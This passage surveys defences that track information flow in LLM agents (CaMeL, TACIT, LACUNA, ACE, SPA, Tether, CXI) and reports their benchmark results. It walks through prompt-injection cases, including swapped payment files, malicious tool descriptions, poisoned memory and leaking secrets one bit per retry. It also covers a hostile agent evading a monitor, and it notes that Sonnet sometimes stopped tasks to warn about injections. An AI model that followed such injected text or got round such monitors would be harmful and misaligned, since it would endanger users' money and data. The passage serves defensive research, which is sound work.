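To test the language, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Like CaMeL, Randori has a model write a complete program for each task. New programs often fail at first, but an error message from a real run could contain untrusted data, and if the model read it, the next version of the program would be untrusted too. Randori therefore tests the program on made-up bank data until it works and only then runs it on the real account. The program may include endorsements, which the model must choose before any real data arrives.

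Garby and colleagues ran each of the 144 pairs of banking user task and attack three times per model. They also reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. Some CaMeL runs didn't finish, so its attack figures cover only completed runs.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75% | 0 of 432 |
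| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 63% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 0 of 357 |

With endorsement allowed, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, and its utility was about the same as that of CaMeL without policies. Turning the policies on cut CaMeL's utility roughly in half. With only 16 banking tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. Garby and colleagues cite another group's test in which CaMeL with policies also scored low on Slack tasks, completing 7 of 21.

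Randori did better than CaMeL for reasons beyond a better interpreter. It enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain why it completed more tasks even without endorsement. Endorsement then let it complete some additional tasks that require the agent to act on a file's contents.

The banking tasks are also a weak test of labels. Even with its policies turned off, CaMeL let through only 5 of 622 attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a normal program for the user's task would never contain, so writing the program first is usually enough to stop it. Only the other 47 pairs test whether the labels add any protection.

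Both successful attacks on Randori targeted a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaces the file with a different payment request. The program had endorsed the file's contents, so the payment went through. Without endorsement, Randori blocks this attack but also can't pay the genuine bill. One of the two successful attacks in the CaMeL paper's own tests was of the same kind, which the paper considers outside the system's scope. A label showing that a payment request came from a file doesn't establish that the bill is genuine.

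The theorems also don't limit how much the planning model endorses. A model could endorse everything it reads, and the integrity checks in the tools would then accept it all. The endorsements are written into the program before it runs, so Garby and colleagues suggest that an analysis tool could first check the program for any that shouldn't be there.

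## Checking generated code before it runs

A tracking interpreter finds a forbidden flow only when the program reaches it, and by then earlier steps may have changed files or sent messages. A compiler can check the whole program before it runs and reject it if it contains a forbidden flow. TACIT, built by Odersky and colleagues at EPFL, uses this approach. Its agents write code in Scala 3, a general-purpose language with an experimental feature that records which outside resources each function can use.

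### A compiler attached as a tool

TACIT runs as an MCP server, so the agent's usual loop doesn't have to change. To read a file or contact a website, the agent calls one of the server's tools and passes a short Scala program as the argument. The server compiles the program and runs it only if it passes every check. The tool result contains either the program's output or the compiler's error messages, which the model can use to correct the program and try again.

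TACIT runs generated code inside the security layer, as CaMeL does, but a developer can attach it like any other tool. Any agent that supports MCP, including Claude Code and Copilot, can connect to it without modification. The protection covers only what passes through the server, so the developer has to turn off any shell or file editor of the agent's own that it could use to get around TACIT. Odersky and colleagues did this when they tested TACIT on coding tasks.

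They also trust less of the system than the designers of FIDES do. They assume the hosted model running the agent may be working for an attacker, but they trust the compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, TACIT's library of functions, and an optional second model on the user's machine.

### The Classified container

TACIT uses "capability" in the older sense of an access token. Scala's capture checking records these capabilities in each function's type. A function of type `String ->{f} Unit` takes text, returns nothing and can use the file `f`. A function with a plain arrow in its type, such as `String -> Unit`, is pure, meaning it holds no capabilities and so can't write to a file, contact a server or print anything.

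Someone first marks certain folders as classified. When a program reads a file from one of them, the text arrives inside a container called `Classified`, and the program has no way to take it out. It can only pass a function to the container's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and puts the result in a new container. `map` accepts only pure functions. The example below adapts a program that an agent wrote during the tests:

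```scala
val githubKey = readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt")
githubKey.map { key => key.length }                        // accepted
githubKey.map { key => println(s"GitHub API Key: $key") }  // rejected
```

The first line reads a password-like key into a container. The second computes the key's length, which also stays in a container. The third would print the key, but printing requires a capability, so the function that does it isn't pure and the compiler reports a type error. The compiler rejects the whole program, so the first line never runs either.

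Some jobs, such as summarising a contract, need a language model. TACIT's `chat` function sends the contents of a container to the trusted local model and returns the answer in another container. The user can read the summary, but the agent that requested it receives only a placeholder.

The container also blocks most implicit flows. In the earlier clinic example, a program could check the medical letter for the diagnosis only inside `map`, where it can't contact anyone. It could still leak a little information through timing, for instance by taking longer when the diagnosis is present.

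### Access to files and the network

Programs gain access to ordinary resources through blocks. Inside a block that starts with `requestFileSystem("/data")`, the code has a capability for that folder. The compiler prevents the capability from leaving the block, even inside a function that the program saves for later. Similar blocks grant access to a list of websites or commands. Opening any of these blocks also requires a capability, so a program can't open one inside `map`.

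A type can't show which file path a program will compute, so TACIT checks the paths while the program runs and stops it if it tries to access anything outside the folder. The program itself specifies which folder, websites or commands it is requesting. The blocks keep its access narrow and easy to review, but they don't check whether a request is reasonable. To block certain websites altogether, a company would have to add that rule to TACIT's library.

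### Safe mode

Ordinary Scala has features that would let a program defeat these checks. For example, an unchecked cast can make the compiler treat a function that prints as pure. TACIT compiles all the agent's code in safe mode, which bans unchecked casts, annotations that turn off checks, and reflection (looking up and calling functions by name while a program runs). Code in safe mode can call global library functions only if they follow the same rules or a programmer has marked them as safe. The compiler doesn't verify that marked functions are safe, so a mistake in one could let data leak.

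Error messages need separate treatment because a failing function could put a secret in one. TACIT turns failures into ordinary values that can stay in the container.

The type system underlying capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode's guarantees would need a further proof. TACIT therefore has less formal support than LLMbda, whose security theorem covers the interpreter that runs the program.

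### Testing for leaks

Odersky and colleagues' main security test used a small software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and confidential reports. They wrote 12 legitimate tasks, some requiring work on the secret files, and paired each with each of 10 injected instructions, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets, either directly or while posing as someone with authority. They ran all 131 trials on each of two models, with and without the `Classified` container. The table shows how often the agent's output contained no secrets.

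| Model | Trials | With `Classified` | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Injected instructions (120) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious requests (11) | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All (131) | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Injected instructions (120) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious requests (11) | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All (131) | 100% | 91.6% |

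The overall figures for unprotected agents look high because most of the trials used injected instructions, which rarely worked. When users asked MiniMax for secrets, they got them in 8 of 11 cases. With the container, neither model leaked anything.

The container did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. The container probably didn't make Sonnet more capable, since Odersky and colleagues note that Sonnet often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

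The test covers only leaks into the agent's output. TACIT doesn't stop unclassified text from influencing the agent, and it has no integrity labels. A hijacked agent can still do anything its capabilities allow, such as deleting unclassified files in a folder it can open.

### The AgentDojo port

To test TACIT on more general attacks, Odersky and colleagues wrote Scala versions of AgentDojo's tools and ran its usual tasks and attacks. They used two models also tested in the CaMeL paper and took their CaMeL figures from it. The table gives the share of user tasks completed in each setting and the total number of successful attacks.

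| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |

The one attack that succeeded against TACIT was in the travel setting. The user asked the agent to book a hotel whose reviews contained the attacker's recommendation for a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer. AgentDojo's code checks whether the answer contains the name of the attacker's hotel, so it counted the attack as successful. The type system worked as designed, because TACIT's rules allow public reviews to reach the user.

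Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's utility as comparable to CaMeL's, which is fair for banking but not for Workspace or Slack. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 28.5 percentage points fewer tasks than CaMeL in Workspace and 21 points fewer in Slack. TACIT's lead in the travel setting is weak evidence of better utility, because CaMeL's 1.4% there is so far below its other results that it probably reflects a specific fault.

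The port also seems to relax the purity rule. Its tools return emails, files and reviews in `Classified` containers, which keeps the attacker's text away from the planning model. But a tool such as `sendMoney` needs an ordinary account number, and a program can get one from a bill only inside `map`. The published signature of `sendMoney` lists no capability, and the model's instructions cover side effects inside `map`. If programs could send money from inside `map`, the compiler's purity check did not protect these tools. The low attack rate would then come mostly from hiding untrusted text from the planning model, as in the dual-LLM pattern, and an altered bill could still change who gets paid.

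### What it costs to write Scala

Most agents call tools directly or write Python, and Scala programs with capture checking are rare in training data. To see whether writing such programs hurts agents' performance, Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, an agent handles simulated customer service conversations. Three models ran each airline and retail task ten times, and all three did slightly better in Scala. The gains ranged from 0.8 percentage points, for DeepSeek V3.2 on airline tasks, to 3.7 points, for gpt-oss-120b on retail tasks. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to the clearly typed tool results and the compiler's error messages.

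The other benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 real software problems from GitHub. MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of them with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems.

These results show that models can write typed Scala well enough to complete the tasks. They are weaker evidence of how much the security rules hinder the models, because the published τ²-bench tools return ordinary values rather than `Classified` ones. The AgentDojo results are better evidence of this effect.

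Failed compilations added little work. On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed a retry, depending on the model and setting, and those programs averaged 1.06 to 1.39 retries. Compiling took less than a second once the system had warmed up. Many errors were unrelated to security. For example, models often wrote prices such as $50 incorrectly because Scala uses the dollar sign to insert a variable into text.

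Building the interfaces is the larger burden. Every agent can reuse TACIT's shared library of about 1,000 lines of Scala, but each set of tools needs its own typed interface, which took a few hundred lines for each τ²-bench setting. A model can draft an interface from a tool's existing schema, but a person who understands the tool should review it, because the interface determines which results arrive in containers and which calls need capabilities. If it omits the capability for a call that sends data, the compiler will treat that call as harmless.

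### Static and runtime checks

TACIT tracks what code can do, which lets the compiler check every path through a program, including branches that might never run. CaMeL instead tracks where data came from.

Odersky and colleagues also argue that TACIT lets agents write a wider range of programs. Programs in CaMeL's Python subset can't define their own functions. To check programs with such functions in advance, a tool without type annotations would have to analyze the whole program to work out which functions each call might run. In the worst case, a precise analysis of this kind takes exponentially longer as the program grows. In TACIT, each function's type lists its capabilities, so the compiler can check one function at a time.

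Their comparison is less convincing about labels disappearing once a value enters a model's conversation as plain text. Labels on individual values do disappear, but a context label would still cover the conversation, and CaMeL's planning model doesn't normally read the tool results.

Runtime checks have an advantage when the right decision depends on the data. In the mailbox example, Alex may send Marco an email's contents only if Marco was among its original recipients. A compiler can't check this before the agent opens the email. `Classified` distinguishes only between protected and unprotected data, so Alex's company would have to protect every email or none. CaMeL can attach a list of readers to each message and check it before the program sends a reply.

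TACIT also has no built-in way to declassify data. If Alex asks the agent to send a confidential plan to a new consultant, a program that follows the purity rule can't do it. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding runtime rules to TACIT's library that could check the actual recipient in such cases.

### LACUNA and programs with gaps

With TACIT, an ordinary agent loop still decides when to write the next program. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, move that decision into the program itself. A developer or a model writes a Scala program with gaps in it, each of the form `agent[T](task)`. Here `task` is a request in ordinary language and `T` is the type of the result. When the program reaches a gap, it works as follows:

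1. The system sends the model the request, the expected type, the surrounding code and a list of the available variables.
2. The model writes Scala code to fill the gap.
3. The compiler checks this code as if a programmer had written it there.
4. If the code passes, it runs and returns a value of type `T`. If not, the model receives the errors and tries again.

The new code may contain more gaps for the model to fill, so a research task can split into smaller questions while it runs. The code can use only the functions and capabilities available at that point in the program. A developer can therefore give the model a network connection for one step and withhold it for the next.

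Zhao and colleagues illustrate the benefit of checking all the generated code before running any of it. In their example, an account holds 100, and a model has to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number. The model writes one statement that correctly subtracts 50 and another that returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects both statements, so the balance stays at 100. In Python, the subtraction would already have happened when the error appeared, and a retry could subtract another 50.

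LACUNA can also make `Classified` more flexible. In TACIT, the agent has to write the function for `map` without seeing the protected document. A LACUNA program can leave a gap inside that function for a trusted local model, which reads the document and writes code to suit it. The compiler still makes sure that this code is pure.

The developer has to turn on capture checking to get this control over information flow. Without it, the compiler checks only for mistakes such as missing names and wrong types. Zhao and colleagues also recommend safe mode, because code could otherwise use reflection or outside commands to get around the checks.

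LACUNA completed more AgentDojo tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight combinations of model and setting, but it let more attacks through, seven with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini-high. Zhao and colleagues explain that an attacker may still persuade the model to misuse a capability that the task needs. For example, the compiler can confirm that an agent is allowed to send messages, but not that the user wanted a particular message.

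The extra flexibility also seems harder for models to use. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's programs on retail tasks. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rejections ranged from 3.2% on retail tasks to 89% on telecom tasks. The type check keeps a weak model's bad programs from running, but the model may never write a good one. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected only 8.6% of DeepSeek's programs, and two-thirds of the questions needed no retry.

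### ACE and malicious tools

Most of the systems described so far rely on someone to vet tool descriptions. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that an attacker may fully control an installed tool, including its description, schema and results. The paper first shows how such a tool can defeat IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each tool in isolation. In its example, a user wants to compare fares from two taxi services. One service's description includes an instruction to leave out its competitor, and IsolateGPT's planning model follows it.

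ACE prevents this by writing the plan before the model has seen any installed tool. The name stands for its three stages:

1. **Abstract.** A model reads only the user's request and, if the developer supplies one, a trusted description of the setting. It invents the tools it would need, such as a document loader and a summariser, and writes a program that uses them in a restricted form of Python.
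2. **Concrete.** A second model matches each imagined tool to an installed one. It considers each pair separately, so one tool's description can't influence the decision about another tool.
3. **Execute.** ACE checks the program's information flows and then runs it, with each tool in its own container.

The flow check uses a lattice of labels like Denning's. Each tool has a clearance, and the user labels the sensitivity of the request. For a call to tool *f* with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, ACE requires that

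ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*x*ₙ) ⊑ ℓ(*f*)

so that the tool has clearance for everything it receives. The result then takes the label ℓ(*f*). If a program loads bank details with a tool labelled "financial" and passes them to an email tool labelled "personal", ACE rejects it.

Loops make this harder. In one example, each round of a loop sends a variable over the network and then loads bank details into it. The first round sends an empty string, but the second sends the bank details. ACE repeats its analysis of the loop until the labels stop changing, which reveals the leak. For conditions, it adds the condition's label to anything that either branch changes. This covers Denning's example, `if a = 0 then b := 0`.

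These labels are coarse because everything a tool returns gets the tool's full clearance, so a lunch menu from a tool cleared for financial data counts as financial. If the user forgets to label a source, ACE won't detect a leak from it.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on 1,054 InjecAgent cases, and none of the attackers' tools ran. Depending on the models, ACE called the correct tool in 60% to 85% of the cases. In 2,000 trials from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it called an attacker's tool three times. The second model chose the tool those times because its description suited the user's request, not because of the injected text. Li and colleagues don't count these calls as security failures, but an attacker who can offer a plausible tool can still get it called. The benchmarks count only calls to attackers' tools, so they don't test how well the flow check prevents leaks.

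On LangChain's tool-use tests, ACE with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 gave correct results in at least 80% of tasks. The matching stage becomes expensive with many tools because it may have to compare every imagined tool with every installed one. With GPT-4o, a typing task cost about $0.01 when one tool could type any letter, and $0.55 when each of 26 tools typed a different letter.

ACE handles one request at a time and doesn't yet support longer conversations. Li and colleagues also offer no formal guarantee that its flow check catches every leak, because Python's behaviour is complex. They suggest designing a simpler language that would make a proof possible.

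## Where values leave the tracked environment

An information-flow guarantee holds only while the system carries labels with the data. CaMeL's interpreter, TACIT's compiler and the FIDES wrapper each cover one part of an agent, called the tracked environment. Every useful agent also has parts outside that environment, such as a chat window, a shell or a database. Garby and colleagues regard this boundary as a more insidious source of mistakes than the quirks of any programming language.

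Sometimes a value leaves the tracked environment without its label. In other cases the label is correct, but something else, such as a refusal, reveals the information.

| Exit | What the system loses | How the loss shows |
|---|---|---|
| Text returned to the planning model | Labels on individual values | The model reuses a secret as if it were ordinary text |
| Answers shown to the user | Control over what the user's software does with them | A chat window contacts an outside server |
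| Errors and retries | A record of what each failure reveals | Similar attempts, some blocked and some not |
| Deliberate releases | The restriction on small answers | Many small answers add up to a whole secret |
| External programs | Labels on files and output | The same command is safe once and unsafe the next time |
| Memory | Labels from earlier sessions | Hostile data takes effect days later |
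| Execution | The link between the approved call and the real one | The action differs from what the policy allowed |

Passing a value to another agent is a further exit, with problems of its own.

### Text returned to the planning model

If a program prints a secret and the framework adds the output to the conversation, the model can repeat or paraphrase the secret in words that no longer carry a label. Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL has a structural gap here, because values lose their labels once they enter a model's conversation as natural language.

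According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) and Willison, CaMeL's planning model never observes the values its program produces within a single request. Values do enter the quarantined model's conversation as plain text, but CaMeL's interpreter calls that model itself, so it can label the answer with everything that went into the question.

The criticism is stronger when an agent handles several requests in a row. A developer who builds a chat assistant on CaMeL has to decide whether the planning model may read earlier answers. If the framework pastes those answers into the history as ordinary text, they lose their tags, as Odersky and colleagues say. A context label on the history would still protect the secrets, but it would also restrict everything the agent did next.

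TACIT avoids the problem by giving each program two output channels. The normal channel goes back to the agent, and the secure channel goes only to the user's terminal. A print statement writes to both. Ordinary values appear the same on both channels, but for a value in a `Classified` container, the agent receives only `Classified(****)` while the user sees the contents.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential incident report. The program has the trusted local model write the summary, then prints it. The user can read it, but the agent gets only asterisks. If the user next asks the agent to save the summary in a classified folder, the agent can write a second program that refers to the summary by name, because TACIT keeps variables between programs in a session. The summary is still in its container. Access to files and websites does not carry over, because those capabilities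 expire at the end of the block that requested them.

The agent can't read the summary, so only the user can catch mistakes in it. The user can also undo the protection by typing a figure from the summary into the next message, which goes to the hosted model as ordinary text. The local model must not retain data from one document while it answers a question about another. The compiler can ensure that the function for calling this model has no access to tools, but whoever runs the model has to make sure it keeps no history.

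### Answers shown to the user

Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential, so FIDES checks its policies only before tool calls. Their formal loop still returns a label with each answer, and they note that a developer can check answers too where this assumption is inappropriate.

If the user reads the answer as plain text in a terminal, the user is its only reader, so the assumption is reasonable for secrets. It fails if the answer appears in a chat window that loads images automatically. If the answer contains an image on an outside server, the window requests the image, and the server's operator receives its web address, which can contain private data. The set of readers has then grown from {user} to {user, server operator}. The wrapper cannot block the request, because the agent made no tool call. Microsoft's advice to treat links as public channels unless they lead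 to approved hosts addresses this, if the software applies it before displaying the answer.

SPA, a system Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, does check answers. Its planning model writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and only a `display` step can show anything to the user. SPA checks each item in that step against a display policy and replaces any item that is too confidential or too untrusted with a redaction marker, so the user can still read the rest. If a tool call breaks a rule, SPA instead rejects the whole plan before it starts.

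Girrens and Wang treat display more gently on the grounds that it has no external side effect. That assumption also fails when a chat window loads images. SPA's display policy applies to each item as a whole, so if it lets the user see private data in a sentence, it will allow the same data in a link. A developer would still need a separate rule for links.

An answer can also be false. Costa and colleagues didn't count planted recommendations as successful attacks on FIDES, so a report of zero successful attacks may leave out answers that mislead the user.

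### Labels on branches that did not run

Garby and colleagues found two ways information can leak past CaMeL's labels. The first occurs inside the interpreter, and Denning's one-line program `if a = 0 then b := 0` illustrates it. Suppose *a* is secret, and *b* is public and starts at 1.

| Secret value of a | Does the assignment run? | b afterwards | CaMeL's label on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0 | Secret |
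| Anything else | No | 1 | Public |

CaMeL raises the label on *b* only if the assignment runs. If the assignment is skipped, *b* keeps its public label, even though its value reveals that *a* is not zero. If a later step sends an email only when *b* is 1, the interpreter treats that condition as public and the policy allows the email. A monitor that follows a single run can't account for assignments skipped in that run, a problem the computer scientist J. S. Fenton described in the 1970s.

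One remedy is to check both branches before the program runs. SPA's checker applies the condition's label to every step in both branches, and variables created inside a branch disappear when the branch ends. ACE's flow check also covers both branches.

### Errors and retries

The second leak is in the ordinary Python loop that runs CaMeL's interpreter and tries again after a failure. Nothing tracks information flow through that loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit.

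Most information-flow systems accept one such bit per run, and so does LLMbda's own theorem. The danger comes from repetition. Garby and colleagues point out that if something outside the interpreter can adapt each attempt to the result of the last, it can recover the entire secret one bit at a time. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so the number of well-chosen yes/no results needed to identify it is at most

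⌈log₂ 10,000⌉ = 14

Both findings show that CaMeL's tracking has gaps, but they don't show that a stranger's email can easily exploit them. CaMeL's planning model writes the program before it reads any outside data, so a leaky program would have to come from a mistake by the model or from something hostile in its trusted input, such as a tool description. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, no attack succeeded while CaMeL's policies were on. The gaps matter most to someone who wants the labels to stay accurate even if the planning model is compromised.

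SPA prevents values from leaving the tracked environment through retries by planning only once per request. If the checker rejects a plan or a tool fails, the request ends, and the planning model receives neither the reason nor any results. Even a harmless error, such as a malformed plan, therefore ends the request.

In LLMbda, a programmer can write the retry loop in the tracked language, so that error messages and the conversation keep their labels between attempts. Wrapping the whole program in another, untracked loop removes this protection.

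TACIT's retries mostly follow compiler errors, which are much safer than runtime errors. The compiler rejects a program before the program reads any data, so the error can't depend on the contents of a secret file. Because runtime errors can reveal those contents, TACIT turns them into values that a program can keep in a `Classified` container. It handles early exits from functions and loops the same way, since Scala 3 implements them as exceptions.

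### Deliberate releases

Some information leaves because a developer has decided to let it. FIDES's type labels, for example, let a policy accept a yes/no answer from a restricted source while refusing free text. Repeated answers add up: *k* answers that each come from a list of *n* options carry at most

*k* × log₂ *n* bits

If each yes/no answer leaks one bit, leaking the four-digit code would take 14 answers, or seven if each answer is a choice from a list of four. FIDES's labels don't count earlier answers, so a policy that allows the first answer also allows the fourteenth. To limit the total leak, a system would have to count every answer that depends on the same secret, including answers from earlier sessions.

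Garby and colleagues object that these releases are hard to audit. Someone reading a log can see that a true/false value passed the policy, but can't tell whether it was a harmless answer about a meeting or one bit of a password.

LLMbda's `endorse` makes some releases easier to find. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that goes further by tying each release to one destination. Suppose an agent reads an error log that names a broken file. Trusted code can check that the name is an allowed path and release it for the `file_path` field of a particular tool call. The same text can't determine which tool runs or fill in a field that records someone's approval. An attacker who can write to the log may still get the agent to open the wrong permitted file, but can't influence the rest of the call.

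### External programs and shells

Coding agents constantly run other programs, such as compilers, test suites and command-line tools. Once one of these starts, neither TACIT's types nor CaMeL's tags follow the data inside it. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge this limit for TACIT, whose guarantee for external commands is only as good as the developer's list of permitted commands. They recommend permitting only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and the Scala build tool `sbt`, and adding a sandbox for critical systems. But `sbt` runs code from the project it builds, so its safety depends on who can edit that project.

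Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, offer a way to extend labels to ordinary programs. Tether, released by Google DeepMind in November 2026, handles each shell command as follows:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, so that any changes are temporary. A proxy holds outgoing network requests.
2. It records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to a server, for example.
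3. It translates these into a sequence of simpler actions, such as read, copy and upload. There are 11 kinds.
4. It checks the actions against a policy, using labels on the files and network addresses. If the policy allows them, Tether saves the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

In an example from the paper, a company lets its agent upload a public status report but wants to keep an inventory file private. The agent runs three commands:

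| Command | Inferred action | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload a public file | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy a sensitive file | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Upload a sensitive file | Refuse | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule that looks only at the text of a command can't tell them apart.

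Tether keeps a label σ(*f*) for the contents of each file *f*, and a context label *T* for the agent. Leaving aside the labels it also keeps for folders, the main rules are:

- When the agent reads *f*: *T* ← *T* ⊔ σ(*f*)
- When the agent writes to *f*: σ(*f*) ← σ(*f*) ⊔ *T*
- When a command copies *f* to *g*: σ(*g*) ← σ(*f*)

Copying leaves *T* unchanged because the agent hasn't seen the contents. But if a program prints anything to the terminal, Tether treats the agent as having read every file the program read.

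Tether has to make cautious assumptions like this because system calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not how it used the data. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether applies the first file's label to the second, even if the two are unrelated. A text search across the whole disk can open secret files and restrict the agent's later actions, even if the search finds nothing in them.

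Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, but also 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which a company might well want to know about. Another 17 blocks came from commands such as broad searches, and seven from requests to servers that the task hadn't declared.

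One evaluation compared Tether with Auto Mode in Claude Code, where a language model reviews each command. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy in its instructions, Auto Mode caught 89.2% and blocked 3.5%. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line doesn't show what a script will do.

The perfect score applies only to runs that Tether can fully track. In 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs, someone would have to judge the content, for example to notice sabotage in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. In a further 36.3% and 71.5% of runs, respectively, the agent used background processes or databases. Tether can block these or ask the user about them, but it can't yet follow data through them. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks,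 so the false-alarm rate may be higher on unfamiliar work.

Machine-checked proofs establish seven properties of Tether's benchmark policy, including that it keeps secret data out of the agent's context. The proofs start from the simplified actions that Tether derives from system calls, so they don't show that this translation is correct. To test the translation, Sistla and colleagues generated random file operations and had a hostile agent try to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of fixes. One of the gaps involved hard links, which give the same file a second name.

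Tether could complement a tracking interpreter, but its labels belong to files and addresses, while CaMeL's belong to values in a program. A system using both would have to convert labels whenever a program started or finished.

### Memory kept between requests

If an agent saves text to a database without its label, the next session starts with unlabelled text. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent stores a confidential financial forecast and, three days later, copies the figures into a report. The figures pass between the two sessions through an ordinary memory write and a later read, so a monitor that restarts with each session never observes the whole flow.

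Girrens and Wang designed SPA for this problem. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. If the planning model reads the stored invoice, the instruction could change the plan. Even if the plan is correct, the agent could send the money to the attacker's account.

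SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. The description gives the format of the value, what it represents and why the agent wanted it. The planning model wrote it from trusted input before any tool ran, so it contains nothing from the invoice. On Tuesday the planning model can read the description but not the value. If it decides that the plan needs the invoice, it includes a `retrieve` step, which loads the value when the plan runs and restores its label:

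ℓ(retrieved value) = ℓ(stored value) ⊔ ℓ(current position in the plan)

The account number is therefore still untrusted on Tuesday, so a payment tool that requires trusted input will reject it. SPA's checker finds this conflict before the plan starts.

To test SPA, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 user tasks into conversations of two to five requests and called the result AgentDojo-MQ. They used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. The table shows three of the versions they compared.

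| What the planning model sees | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions only | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The attack rates provide little evidence about how well SPA protects memory, because attacks almost never worked even when the planning model could read everything in storage and no labels applied. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo's attack text is a weak test of poisoned memory. Two of the successful attacks with checks on were in travel runs whose plans SPA had already rejected, so they look like scoring errors.

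Hiding the stored values lowered task completion by 3.4 percentage points, and the label checks lowered it by another 27.2. With the checks on, about 45% of runs stopped because the plan broke a flow rule. Usually the plan passed untrusted results to a tool that required trusted input, which many ordinary tasks need to do. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate rules for each argument, or endorsing results after an explicit check, so that some of these runs could finish.

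Descriptions seem to be enough for finding old results. When an earlier request had stored what a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time with checks off and 89.9% with checks on. If cases where the earlier request stored nothing suitable are counted as failures, the rates fall to 80.1% and 73.4%.

### From the approved call to the real action

A policy check approves a description of an action, and other software then carries it out. That software may fill in default values, repair a malformed argument or repeat the call after a timeout. The data may also change before the action runs. Suppose a checker approves an agent's patch to a code repository, and a colleague edits the same files before the patch goes in. The same patch may now have a different effect.

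CXI, which Santos-Grueiro published in July 2026, binds the approval to the exact action. Before a call can run, the system writes a manifest that identifies the following:

- the tool and the exact arguments
- the account whose authority the call uses
- the state of the files or other data it will act on
- the version of the policy
- the evidence that each protected argument came from an acceptable source

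The system then computes a digest, a short code that changes if anything in the manifest changes. If a component edits an argument after the check, the digest no longer matches and the call fails.

CXI approves the effect of a patch, shell command or database query rather than just its text, because the same text can have different effects depending on where it runs. Approval of a patch, for example, covers a specific change to named files, starting from a specific version of the repository. If a colleague edits those files before the patch is applied, the agent needs a new approval.

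The call itself also needs permission. CXI uses a capability in the older sense, a token that grants access. Each token is good for one call, and a ledger records when the agent uses it, so an untrusted document can't cause a second payment by making the agent repeat a legitimate one. The ledger can't guarantee that an outside service acts exactly once, because the service also has to recognise duplicates.

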